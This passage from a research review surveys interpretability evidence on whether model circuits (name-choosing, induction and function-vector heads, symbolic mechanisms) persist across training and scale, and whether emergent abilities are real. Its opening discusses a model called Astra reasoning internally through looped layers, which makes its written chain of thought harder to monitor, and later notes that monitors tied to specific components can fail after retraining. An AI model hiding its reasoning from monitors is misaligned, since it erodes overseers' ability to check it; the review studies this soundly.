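According to Subramani, OpenAI attributes the gain to Astra being more intelligent, not to its looped design or to any training against written reasoning. Subramani objects that this doesn't explain the gain, because some specific mechanism must allow the model to retrieve and combine more facts. He thinks looping is a good candidate.

The system card rules out less. OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes don't explain why Astra can control the content of its chain of thought better than earlier models. Controlling a chain of thought is a different ability from reasoning without one, although OpenAI found that the two are correlated. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026), Pachocki also expects written reasoning to become harder to monitor for reasons that don't depend on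 architecture, and he promised more details of Astra's design later.

Greater intelligence could correspond to a real change in mechanism. A better-trained model might store more facts in both early and late layers, or identify the intermediate answers sooner. It might also get more practice at hidden reasoning. Astra writes shorter chains of thought than Sol and more often leaves them empty or nearly empty. If training rewarded short written reasoning, it would also have rewarded doing more of the reasoning internally. Redwood Research notes that earlier work trained models to do several written steps in one pass without making the models deeper. The time horizon had also been growing for years before the reports about Astra's loops, so hidden reasoning can improve without loops.

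Redwood Research is unsure why Astra is less monitorable, but finds the public evidence consistent with greater depth contributing significantly. Looping seems a plausible contributor to the multi-hop gain because it removes a known obstacle to combining remembered facts, but it is a weaker explanation for the whole increase. Filler tokens still improved Astra's score in competition mathematics by about 12 percentage points, so the model also benefits from more parallel computation, which loops don't provide in the same way.

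This evidence doesn't show that Astra developed a mechanism at a certain size, because Sol and Astra may differ in size and training as well as in design. A controlled test would train two models of the same size on the same text, one looped and one not, and compare how many facts they can combine. OpenAI could also test whether the longer chains fail first when Astra runs with fewer loops, provided the model still worked normally on other tasks.

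Identifying the mechanism would require examining a model's internal state. People who worked with the model from Geiping and colleagues report that they could decode its state into words after each loop. If a looped model uses its second pass to retrieve a second fact, the bridge entity should be readable after the first pass, and replacing it at that point should change the final answer. Researchers can already run this experiment on small open-weight looped models.

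## Whether mechanisms stay the same once they exist

Suppose OpenAI found the circuit behind Astra's longer chains of hidden reasoning. The finding would apply to the next model only if that model had the same circuit. Researchers usually analyse a model after training, so they don't see whether its circuits were different earlier or how further training would change them.

Three things about a mechanism could stay the same. The function is what the model does, such as choosing the right name to end a sentence. The algorithm is the steps it takes to do this. The components are the particular attention heads and MLPs that carry out those steps. A model can keep its function but change its algorithm, or keep its algorithm but run it on different components.

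### Choosing between John and Mary

Researchers have often studied how models complete sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The function here is to prefer "Mary" to "John". Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, describe the algorithm in Pythia, a family of open models from EleutherAI:

1. Induction heads, and other heads that attend to an earlier copy of the current token, detect that "John" has occurred twice.
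2. S-inhibition heads (the "S" stands for "subject") pass this information to the end of the sentence, where it steers later heads away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Copy-suppression heads lower the score of "John".

The components, meaning the particular heads that fill these roles, can change. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion training tokens. It suddenly stopped being one at about 30 billion, but the model kept choosing the right name.

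To find out whether the algorithm had changed too, Tigges and colleagues used the snapshots that EleutherAI saved while training each model on 300 billion tokens. They traced the circuits for four tasks in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Besides choosing the name, the models had to choose a pronoun to match a name, make a verb agree with its subject, and complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year.

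They examined the algorithm itself only for the name task. For each step, they calculated

$$\frac{\text{effect of removing the heads assigned to this step}}{\text{effect of removing every component that could do it}}$$

Once the circuit had formed, this ratio was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads in the last step. It didn't change sharply when individual heads gained or lost their roles. The same was true in every model from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The smallest model, which was below this range, never learned the task. The models differed slightly. For example, the 160-million-parameter model used only induction heads to detect the repeated name, while larger models also used the other kind of head.

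The timing was similar across sizes as well. Name-mover heads appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens, just before or while the models learned the task. Larger models didn't always learn it faster. Those with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters learned to choose the name about as slowly as the one with 160 million.

This is good evidence that one algorithm persisted while its components changed, but weaker evidence that algorithms persist in general. Tigges and colleagues identified the algorithm's steps at the end of training and then looked for those steps in earlier snapshots. With a ratio of 50%, the models could also be reaching the answer in other ways. All the models also learned from the same text with much the same set-up, which makes them more likely to reach the same solution.

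### The same neurons feeding a different head

In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) later followed the components involved in verb agreement more closely, using the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and ten training runs of the 410-million-parameter one. The models had to continue "The key to the cabinet" with "is" and "The keys to the cabinet" with "are". They learned this within the first 2% of training. Across the ten runs of the smaller model, median accuracy was 96.9% at that point and 91.7% at the end.

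The circuit kept changing after accuracy had settled. In the 1-billion-parameter model, two attention heads at first carried the information about whether the subject was singular or plural, but later a third head carried most of it. The neurons (single units in the MLPs) that registered this information were more stable. Many stayed in use throughout, and only the head they fed into changed.

Yao and colleagues also looked for the smallest group of neurons that accounted for at least half of the effect. In the 1-billion-parameter model, this group had about 42 neurons at step 8,000, 21 at step 18,000 and 41 at step 50,000. All 21 neurons in the step 18,000 group were also in the step 8,000 group, and 20 of them were in the step 50,000 group. The circuit therefore kept a stable core even though its measured size changed.

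Whether components seem stable depends partly on how finely researchers divide the model. In Llama 3.2 3B, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found 17 components that belonged to the circuits for all six tasks it tested. Fourteen were whole MLPs and three were attention heads, one of them an attention sink. But only a small fraction of neurons recurred, even between examples of the same task. Researchers who compare whole components may therefore conclude that two circuits match because both use the same large, general-purpose parts. If they compare neurons instead, they may conclude that a circuit has changed when only the example is different.

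### Three models that emphasise different heads

Models from different developers resemble each other less than the Pythia models do. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) compared how Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE choose between two names. OLMoE has 7 billion parameters but uses only about 1 billion for each token. Xu identified heads by what they attend to, removed one group at a time, and compared the damage with that from removing random heads in the same layers.

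A different group of heads mattered most in each model. In Pythia, removing the previous-token heads lowered accuracy by 82 percentage points. In OLMo, removing the S-inhibition heads lowered it by 32 points, compared with an average of about 7 for random heads. In OLMoE, removing the name movers lowered it by 18 points, compared with less than 1 for random heads. Removing the name movers from Pythia 1B raised its accuracy by 7 points, although Tigges and colleagues had found such heads central to the Pythia circuit.

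The two results for Pythia may be compatible. Tigges and colleagues measured how much of the direct effect on the output passed through certain heads, while Xu measured accuracy after removing those heads, which lets other heads compensate. When Xu removed the name movers and the S-inhibition heads together, accuracy fell from 90.4% to 37.6%, and the model came to prefer the wrong name. The late heads therefore contribute, but the model can compensate for losing some of them. Xu's comparison shows that the three models depend on these heads to different degrees, but not that they use three different algorithms.

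### Induction heads that translate

Induction heads are defined only by their copying of repeated sequences. In a larger model, a head that meets this definition can also do other things. Olsson and colleagues described three such heads in their 13-billion-parameter model.

One attention head mostly copies text word for word. Another helps translate between English, French and German. When the model is partway through a translation, this head attends to the word in the original text that should be translated next, skipping back and forth where the word order differs. A third head can match patterns. The researchers gave the model lines of text that followed one of four templates, each with its own number. At the end of "January bird", the head attended mainly to "April fish", which has the same template, and not to "grey bird", which shares a word. Across similar problems, about 65% of its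 attention went to lines with the right template.

All three heads could be using a more general version of the same algorithm. If earlier layers represent "cat" and the French "chat" similarly, the usual search for an earlier match can also find a translation. But Olsson and colleagues couldn't confirm this by tracing the circuits, and they present the three heads as anecdotal examples.

### Induction heads that become something else

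Some heads stop doing induction. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares induction heads with function vector heads, which encode the task that a prompt demonstrates. For example, a prompt might list "hot: cold" and "tall: short" and then ask for the opposite of "big". To test a head, Yin and Steinhardt averaged its output over many prompts for one task. They then replaced the head's output with this average on a prompt whose example answers had been shuffled, which obscured the task. If the right answer became more likely, the head was carrying information about the task.

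Researchers studied attention heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, and in seven Pythia models they followed the heads through eight snapshots from training. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000. Function vector heads, which encode tasks, appeared at around step 16,000 and strengthened gradually. Many function vector heads had earlier been strong induction heads, and their induction scores fell as their new role developed, but no head changed from a function vector head to an induction head.

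Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction heads are precursors of a different mechanism, function vector heads. However, some function vector heads never had high induction scores, so this can't be the only way they form. Yin and Steinhardt propose removing induction heads during training to see whether function vector heads still form, which would be a much better test than tracking the scores.

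The relative importance of the two kinds of head also changes as models grow. In the 70-million-parameter model, removing either kind reduced few-shot accuracy (accuracy on tasks that the prompt demonstrates with examples) by a similar amount. In models above 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads reduced it about as little as removing random heads, provided the strongest function vector heads remained. Removing function vector heads still reduced it severely. Yin and Steinhardt conclude that this is evidence against strong versions of universality.

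This result weakens the hypothesis that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models, at least if "in-context learning" means learning a task from examples. But on the measure that Olsson and colleagues used, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, induction heads still mattered more than function vector heads in models above 345 million parameters. That gap narrowed as the models grew.

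### In-context learning that fades

So far, the functions themselves have persisted, but in some small models in-context learning appears and then disappears. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained 12-layer transformers on images of handwritten characters. Each input had eight labelled images and a ninth to label. The context always included the right label, and each character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could either read the answer from the context or memorise it.

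The researchers tested whether the model was using the context by giving it inputs with new, arbitrary labels, which it could learn only from the context. Accuracy on this test rose, then declined over a much longer period, while the training loss kept falling. Earlier researchers with the same set-up had stopped training after 500,000 steps, before accuracy peaked. Making the model deeper had no consistent effect. Adding more characters slowed the decline, and a penalty on large weights seemed to prevent it.

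*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) examines the internal mechanisms of a two-layer version with two labelled images in each input. The model ended up using both memory and context. It memorised each character's label, then looked for that label in the context and copied it, regardless of which image it was next to. When the researchers swapped the two labels in the context, the model gave the label next to the matching image early in training and the memorised label later.

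The second-layer heads had been induction heads, and they hardly changed during this transition even though they became part of a different algorithm. When the researchers replaced the second layer in earlier snapshots with its final version, the models behaved almost exactly as before, except at the very start of training. The change was in the first layer, where heads that had attended to the previous token began attending to the current token.

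This is the reverse of what happened in Pythia, where the heads changed and the algorithm persisted. The change would not have affected the model's accuracy on ordinary training examples, since both algorithms give the same answer there.

The researchers extended their earlier toy model of an induction circuit to explain the timing. With single numbers in place of vectors, the loss is

$$\big[(1-abc)^2+\mu\big]\,(1-dbc)^2+\alpha\,a^2d^2$$

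Here $b$ and $c$ represent the shared second layer. The first layer contributes $a$ to in-context learning and $d$ to the algorithm that replaces it. In the full version, $d$ is a longer vector and takes more time to learn, so $abc$ grows first. But because $\mu$ is above zero, in-context learning can't remove all the loss. As $d$ grows, the last term penalises having both mechanisms, and $a$ falls back to zero. If $\mu$ is zero, in-context learning is just as good in the long run, and the model keeps it.

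This suggested a way to make in-context learning last. In the original data, the context contained a different drawing of the same character, which is harder to match than an identical one. When Singh and colleagues used the identical drawing instead, in-context learning persisted in both the two-layer model and a 12-layer one.

Induction heads seem to last in language models. This may be because ordinary text is full of identical repeats, such as a surname that appears many times, and keeps introducing new names that a model can't have memorised. In the Pythia models, the average strength of induction heads levelled off or declined slightly after the early rise, but there was nothing like the complete loss seen in the image experiments. The image experiments show that a mechanism can disappear while training is going well, but they aren't evidence that large language models are likely to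 lose in-context learning.

### Attention type and the shape of a circuit

The number of attention heads a circuit uses, and where they are, may depend more on the architecture than on model size. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) compared Pythia with Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. In Pythia, every attention head computes its own queries, keys and values. Qwen2.5 uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values to save memory. For example, each layer of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 has 12 heads but only two such sets.

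Venkatesh removed heads one at a time, starting with the most important, until performance had fallen by 80%. Here is how many it took in the four larger models:

| Model | Choosing a name | Continuing a repeated sequence | Recalling facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The difference between model families is much larger than the difference between sizes. Venkatesh attributes this to grouped-query attention and argues that circuits in models that use it should be easier to study and monitor. Many recent models use grouped-query attention, so this would help interpretability research.

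Attention type may not explain the difference, though. Removing a shared set of values disables six or seven heads at once in these Qwen models, so removing "one head" is a bigger intervention there than in Pythia. On names and facts, the crucial head in both Qwen models is in the first layer, and damaging it could garble the input for every later layer. Venkatesh compared this head with random heads in the middle layers, but other heads in the first layer would have been a better control. As Venkatesh acknowledges, the two families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training method. The study supports the claim that a circuit's shape can vary a great deal between families, but it doesn't establish that attention type is the cause.

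It can be hard to decide whether a small model has a mechanism. Venkatesh found no working induction circuit in the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, while Tigges and colleagues found induction heads in its circuit for choosing names. The model did very badly at continuing random sequences in Venkatesh's test, but its top induction score was 0.67, not far below the 0.77 of the 6.9-billion-parameter model. The smaller model may have a head that attends to the right token but doesn't influence the output enough.

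### More components in larger models

Larger models tend to use more components for the same task. In the Pythia study, circuit size correlated positively with model size on all four tasks, with coefficients from 0.6 to 0.9. Each correlation is based on only a handful of model sizes, so the weaker ones could be due to chance.

In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) found a similar trend in how models work out who did what to whom, such as recognizing that the dog is the agent in "The dog took a long walk". They removed whole attention layers and MLPs one at a time and measured how much worse the model became at identifying agents. In their smallest model, with 0.4 million parameters, an average of 2.3 of the 4 components accounted for 80% of the total effect. In GPT-2 Medium, with 355 million parameters, an average of 21.3 of the 48 components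 did.

They describe this as a shift from concentrated to distributed computation. The number of components involved rises, but their share of the model falls from 58% to 44%. A deeper model has more components in total, so the rising count alone doesn't show that the computation has become more evenly spread.

Small and large models can also depend on the same kind of neuron to different degrees. Removing neurons that respond to agents lowered GPT-2 Small's score by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale but lowered GPT-2 Medium's by only 0.8. In Pythia, the drop shrank from 8.3 points at 70 million parameters to nothing measurable at 410 million. However, Griffiths and Musolesi selected at most 20 neurons per layer regardless of the model's width, so they removed a smaller fraction of the neurons in larger models. The trend also didn't hold for neurons that respond to times, which mattered more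 in GPT-2 Medium than in GPT-2 Small.

### Features shared between languages

As models grow, separate mechanisms can also merge. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and much of the circuit was the same each time. Shared features represented smallness and the idea of an opposite, and language-specific features then produced the answer in the right language.

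They also compared which features were active on translations of the same text. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as large in Haiku as in a smaller Anthropic model. The smaller model could therefore have partly separate mechanisms for the same task in English and Chinese, where Haiku has one. However, the comparison involves only two models, and the researchers extracted each model's features with a separately trained tool, so it doesn't isolate the effect of size.

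If the trend is real, it is encouraging for some safety methods, because a monitor that reads a shared feature for a concept should work in languages its developers never tested. But a monitor built on a small model's English-only feature might need rebuilding for a larger model, even if both models behave identically in English.

### How far the evidence reaches

These studies cover models far smaller than the leading ones. The largest model tested for whether an algorithm persists had 2.8 billion parameters, and the largest in the work on function vector heads had 7 billion. GPT-3 already had 175 billion in 2020. The largest model in any circuit analysis these papers cite is Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters. According to Venkatesh's summary, the standard techniques worked on Chinchilla, but the researchers only partly understood the components they found.

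The choice of tasks may matter even more than size. Researchers picked tasks that small models can do, and such tasks may have few good solutions. Tigges and colleagues think harder tasks, which allow more algorithms, may well show different trends. Rhyming already shows a difference, since Gemma 3 27B stores the rhyme at the line break and the larger Llama 3.1 70B doesn't. But Gemma 2 2B and Claude may use similar steps to work out that Austin is the capital of the state containing Dallas.

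Current models also go through a lot of further training after they learn to predict text, and most of these studies left it out. Kong, Lee and Jo (2026) studied an extreme case in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*. They compared two 7-billion-parameter models with versions that other developers had retrained to fill in masked words anywhere in a text, instead of writing from left to right. For each model and task, they identified the 1,000 most influential connections between components.

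On the task of choosing a name, 19% of the influential connections found in either the original or the retrained version appeared in both for one pair, and 9% for the other. On a puzzle that requires combining numbers to reach a target, the figures were about 1% and 3%. The influential parts for the puzzle also moved from around layer 17 to around layer 5, while those for the name task moved slightly later. Kong and colleagues conclude that retraining largely preserves mechanisms for tasks that depend mostly on earlier text. That seems too strong for the name task, where most of the influential connections changed. Ordinary post-training keeps the left-to-right objective and probably changes less, but this experiment can't show how much less.

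It is reasonable to expect a larger model from the same family, trained on similar text, to perform a simple function with a similar algorithm. There is much less reason to expect it to use corresponding heads, or to expect another developer's model to rely on the same steps to the same degree. A developer whose monitor relies on particular components should therefore locate them again after each substantial round of training, even if the model's test scores haven't changed.

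## How gradual change can look like a sudden arrival

Many of the cases so far depend on a difference between two model sizes. For example, Gemma 3 27B uses the line break to plan a rhyme, while Gemma 3 12B doesn't. The mechanism may appear abruptly between those sizes. But the scoring rule, luck in a single training run, a tool that misses weak mechanisms, or a difference in training data could each produce a similar difference. Smooth curves can also mislead, because many abrupt changes can add up to a gradual one.

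### Marking a whole answer right or wrong

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. It argued that extrapolating from smaller models could not predict such abilities. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) replied that many of the reported jumps come from the way researchers score the answers.

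Suppose a model gets each token right with probability $p$, and an answer has $L$ tokens. If the errors are independent, the probability of a perfect answer is $p^L$. Real errors aren't independent, but the formula reproduces the shape of the published jumps fairly well.

In a hypothetical family of models, loss per token falls to a quarter of its previous value with every tenfold increase in parameters. Each answer is ten tokens long.

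| Parameters | Loss per token | Each token right | Wrong tokens per answer | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100M | 1.6 | 20% | 8.0 | 0.00001% |
| 1B | 0.4 | 67% | 3.3 | 2% |
| 10B | 0.1 | 90% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 100B | 0.025 | 98% | 0.2 | 78% |

The biggest improvement per token comes between 100 million and 1 billion parameters, but the score for whole answers barely moves in that range. Above 1 billion parameters, that score jumps from 2% to 37%. A small test exaggerates the effect. On 50 questions, the 1-billion-parameter model would have a 40% chance of getting none right, and a researcher might conclude that it can't do the task at all.

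Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern in four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. On two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, the share of exactly correct answers seemed to jump as the models got larger. When the researchers instead counted how many token edits each answer needed to be correct, the same outputs showed smooth improvement with size. With more test questions, even the smallest model got more answers exactly right than chance would predict.

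"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examined a list of claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of the claims used one of two all-or-nothing scores: whether the output matched the target exactly, or whether the model ranked the right option first. For Google's LaMDA models, the jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when the score used the probabilities the models gave to the options. The paper also produced a jump in image networks by counting an image as correctly reconstructed only if its error fell below a chosen cutoff.

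Some jumps remain when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compares training snapshots on two multiple-choice exams. It reports that performance started to improve only once pretraining loss fell below a certain level, whether performance was measured by accuracy or by the probability of the right option. Schaeffer and colleagues claim only that researchers created some emergent abilities by their choice of measurement, not that such abilities are impossible.

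If scoring fully explains the apparent jump, there is no discontinuity in the mechanism. Scores alone can't establish this, because they measure only a model's outputs. The same smooth rise in $p$ could come from one circuit that slowly strengthens or from several that each form abruptly. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) argues that the only way to find out is to examine changes in the network's internal representations.

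Internal measurements can have the same problem, because counts of outlier features and induction heads also depend on cutoffs. The choice of horizontal axis matters too. Outlier activations, for example, seem to spread less suddenly when plotted against perplexity. Researchers who look inside a model therefore still need a continuous measure, such as the change in a word's probability when they remove a component.

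### One training run per size

A number called the seed determines a training run's random starting weights and the random order in which it goes through its data. Two models of the same size, trained on the same text but with different seeds, can differ in what they can do. Developers of large models can rarely afford more than one run of each size.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. They varied the number of layers or attention heads, and trained 200 models of each size with different seeds. At many sizes the results fell into two groups, with some models adding the longer numbers well and others failing almost completely.

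As the models grew, the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. But the share of runs with more than 20% accuracy rose gradually around that point, and so did the average accuracy of those runs. Someone who had trained only one model per size would probably have seen just the abrupt switch.

Training only one model of each size can make a gradual change look like a threshold. Suppose a model's chance of acquiring a skill is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% at five increasing sizes. A researcher who trains one model of each size has a 57% chance of finding a clean threshold, with failures below it and successes above it. The threshold could fall between any two neighbouring sizes, and a second set of runs would probably put it somewhere else or show no clean threshold. With a hundred runs of each size, the steady rise from 10% to 90% would be obvious.

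Zhao and colleagues still found two groups when they replaced the share of perfect answers with a continuous measure, the largest loss on any token in the answer, so scoring doesn't explain the split. Individual models had either learned to add longer numbers or failed to.

Highly successful runs also required a minimum size, appearing abruptly at three layers in one series and at two heads per layer in the other. Widening a one-layer model never helped, although one-layer models could add shorter numbers perfectly. But most runs succeeded only at sizes well above these minimums. A researcher looking at one run per size could easily mistake the size at which success becomes likely for the smallest size at which it is possible.

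Zhao and colleagues couldn't train a large language model hundreds of times, so they instead took two Qwen2.5 models, reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, and continued training on mixtures of news and multiple-choice questions. They repeated this 80 times for each mixture. When questions made up 10% of the text, the 0.5-billion-parameter models split into two groups. One group failed to answer in the right format, and the other scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. All the 1.5-billion-parameter models scored around that level or better.

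Adding questions to the training text had much the same effect as using a larger model. When questions made up 5% of the text, most of the smaller models failed, but above 20%, all of them learned the format. The test is limited because every run kept the same lower layers and the runs differed mostly in whether they learned the format. Still, it shows that a difference between two model sizes can be a difference in how reliably they learn.

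*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines when skills appear during training, using ten training runs for each of five Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters. In one test, models had to continue a repeated pattern, which takes much the same steps as an induction head performs. Some of the smallest models never learned to do this, but all those with 160 or 410 million parameters did. Larger models learned it earlier on average.

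Within a run, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between two neighbouring snapshots. Later in training, snapshots are 1,000 steps apart, about 0.7% of the whole run. The jump came at different steps for different seeds, so an average over many seeds would rise more gradually than any individual model did. This evidence comes from single prompts, but Baherwani and colleagues report similar results with several prompts for a task.

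If the outcome depends on chance, a training run can therefore still contain a real discontinuity, but there is no reason to tie it to a particular number of parameters. Luck is hard to rule out for the Gemma 3 models too. If each of the four sizes had the same 25% chance of using the line break to plan a rhyme, the largest would be the only one to succeed about 11% of the time.

### Circuits that the tools may miss

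Researchers can also mistake a mechanism they can't detect for one that isn't there. An example comes from agent memory, software that stores facts from a user's conversations so that a language model can use them in later sessions. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, studied three tasks that the model performs for this software:

- **Write:** extract a fact from a conversation.
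- **Manage:** decide whether to add a fact, update or delete an old one, or change nothing.
- **Read:** answer a question using stored facts.

These steps can fail without an obvious error. In one case, a Qwen-3 model with 0.6 billion parameters replaced a fact about the user's car with an unrelated preference for hiking, while the 8-billion-parameter version kept the fact about the car.

The researchers used transcoders to trace a feature circuit for each task, much as Hanna and Ameisen did for "a" and "an". They then set ten of the circuit's main features to zero and measured how much the probability of the model's own prediction changed. For comparison, they did the same to randomly chosen features in the same layers. The table gives the difference between the two effects, in percentage points, for the model using a memory system called mem0.

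| Model | Write | Manage | Read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 0.6B | 0.4 | 25.9 | 1.2 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 69.7 | 41.7 | 37.4 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 22.4 | 17.2 | 14.2 |
| Qwen-3 14B | 35.1 | 4.8 | 14.6 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 6 | 27 | 5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 29 | 41 | 33 |

The smallest Qwen-3 model has a clear circuit for managing memory, but its results for writing and reading are indistinguishable from zero. Both become large at 4 billion parameters. Gemma 3 shows a similar pattern between 1 and 4 billion. Mao and colleagues conclude that small models can decide what to do with a memory before they can reliably extract or use its content.

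Some evidence suggests that the mechanism really is absent from the smallest model. When the researchers replaced that model's MLPs with transcoders, its top prediction stayed the same 98.7% of the time, so the transcoders weren't simply too poor to represent it. The features the researchers found for reading responded to the prompt's formatting, not to the stored facts. The method did find a strong circuit for managing memory in the same model.

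Yet this model answered 34% of the questions correctly, so it must have had some way to produce those answers. Reading a stored fact often means copying words from the prompt, and attention heads do much of a model's copying. The circuits in this study include only the MLPs, with attention patterns held fixed, so they could miss the mechanism in a small model that relies mainly on attention.

A mechanism spread over many features would also be hard to detect by removing only ten. Removing ten writing features had a much smaller effect at 8 billion parameters than at 4 billion. When the researchers removed 100, the effect at 8 billion rose from 22.4 to 35.8 points, while at 4 billion it hardly changed. They concluded that the larger model spreads the computation over more features. In the 0.6-billion-parameter model, the writing and reading features were spread over ten layers, so removing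 100 features would be a useful test there too.

The memory management results show why the size of the effect doesn't measure how much of a mechanism a model has. The effect is five times as large at 0.6 billion parameters as at 14 billion, but the smaller model doesn't necessarily manage memory better.

The prompt also matters. With A-MEM, another memory system, which stores facts in a more structured form, the 0.6-billion-parameter model did have a detectable circuit for writing, so it can't lack all the machinery for that task. The larger models don't seem to build their circuits specially for memory either. Writing and reading share a group of late features that already exists in the base model, where it helps tie an answer to the text in the prompt.

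The safest conclusion is that writing and reading memory come to depend more on a few MLP features somewhere between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. The change could be sudden, an existing mechanism could gradually become more concentrated, or the models could shift from relying on attention to relying on MLPs. Testing the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model, which Mao and colleagues left out, would have narrowed the range. Patching attention heads in the smallest model would help show how it finds its answers.

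### More varied data instead of a larger model

A larger model often learns from more varied text, and that text, rather than the model's size, may produce a new mechanism. Researchers have tested this for a mechanism that applies abstract rules.

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave Llama 3 70B short sequences of random tokens that followed one of two rules. In the ABA rule, the first and third tokens matched, as in "cat tree cat". In the ABB rule, the second and third matched. After two complete examples, the model had to finish a third, such as "road fish", with "road" for ABA or "fish" for ABB. It was right 95% of the time.

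They found a circuit with three kinds of attention heads:

1. Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, compare the tokens in each example. They mark the last token as an A or a B according to which earlier token it matches, so "cat" in "cat tree cat" becomes an A.
2. Symbolic induction heads, in the middle layers, use the examples to predict whether the missing token is an A or a B.
3. Retrieval heads, in later layers, find the word that has this role in the unfinished example. Here A means "road".

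To separate roles from words, the researchers compared prompts in which the same word had role A in one and role B in the other. Patching activations from one prompt into the other could change the answer to fit the other rule. When they removed the most important heads of any one kind, the probability of the right answer soon fell to zero. The representations weren't perfectly abstract, since they retained some information about the particular words.

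These experiments show that a large model has the mechanism, but they don't show how large a model must be to have it. Smaller models may well have related parts. The symbolic induction heads in Llama 3 70B were largely the same heads that carry function vectors ($r = 0.82$) and overlapped very little with ordinary induction heads ($r = 0.13$). Yin and Steinhardt found function vector heads in models with as few as 70 million parameters.

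Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained models from scratch on a similar task. Most had the design of the smallest GPT-2, with about 86 million parameters. To test for the mechanism, they averaged the model's activations at the last token of many examples, separately for ABA and ABB. On new problems, they subtracted one average and added the other, and counted a flip if the model then followed the other rule. A high flip rate shows that the model uses a representation of the rule that works across different words.

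Four changes to the training data raised the flip rate:

- With 200 different training examples it was near zero, and with 100,000 or more it was 100%. The models with very few examples didn't learn to solve new problems at all.
- With a vocabulary of 50 words it was 0%, with 100 words 5%, and from 500 words upward nearly 100%.
- With a vocabulary of 100 words, it rose from 5% for two rules to 95% for ten. The ten rules also used longer sequences, so the number of rules wasn't the only difference.
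- When any word could be an A or a B, it was 98%. When every word had only one role during training, it fell to nearly zero.

In the last comparison, all the models answered ordinary test questions almost perfectly, so their accuracy on those questions did not reveal the difference between them. Models that had seen each word in only one role could answer by memorising the roles. With a vocabulary of 100 words, these models failed when the researchers reversed the roles, as one would expect if they had not learned a general rule.

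Model size had the opposite effect from what the usual account of emergence would suggest. Li and Webb compared the 86-million-parameter model with one that had about 0.5 million parameters, using the 50-word vocabulary. When each model's accuracy had just settled above 95%, the flip rate was 96% for the small model and 0% for the large one.

The large model had learned the task sooner by relying on statistics of individual words. Its flip rate rose only after about 6.5 times as many training steps as the small model's. Li and Webb think that the small model lacked the capacity to rely on these statistics, so it had to learn the rule directly. A researcher who tested both models at the right point in training could therefore have found the mechanism in the small model and concluded that the large one lacked it.

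The comparison has only two model sizes, which differ in depth, width and number of heads. Li and Webb's models also used a different mechanism from the one in Llama 3 70B. They had symbol abstraction heads but no symbolic induction heads or retrieval heads, and instead moved the representations of the two candidate words so that the right one reached the output. The result therefore concerns one part of the Llama circuit. Even a network without attention reached a flip rate of 100% with a large vocabulary, so this test can't establish that two networks carry out the rule in the same way.

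Diversity could produce a real discontinuity over training time, because flip rates sometimes rose sharply long after accuracy had settled. The apparent threshold in vocabulary size is less certain, because models with 50 or 100 words also developed the mechanism if trained for long enough. Part of the jump between 100 and 500 words is therefore due to when the researchers measured it. Model size may not have caused either change.

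### Many small jumps in a smooth curve

Sudden changes can also look gradual. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a language model learns many separate skills, each of them abruptly, but that its average loss still falls smoothly because each skill affects only a small share of the text.

They call these skills quanta. A quantum might be a fact or a small algorithm, and a model either has it or doesn't. They assume that models learn the most useful skills first, and that the usefulness of skills follows a power law. The $k$th skill helps with a fraction of tokens

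$$p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

where $\alpha$ is above zero. If each skill saves the same amount of loss on the tokens where it helps, then the loss that remains after learning $n$ skills comes from all the others:

$$L_n - L_\infty \propto \sum_{k=n+1}^{\infty} k^{-(\alpha+1)} \approx \frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

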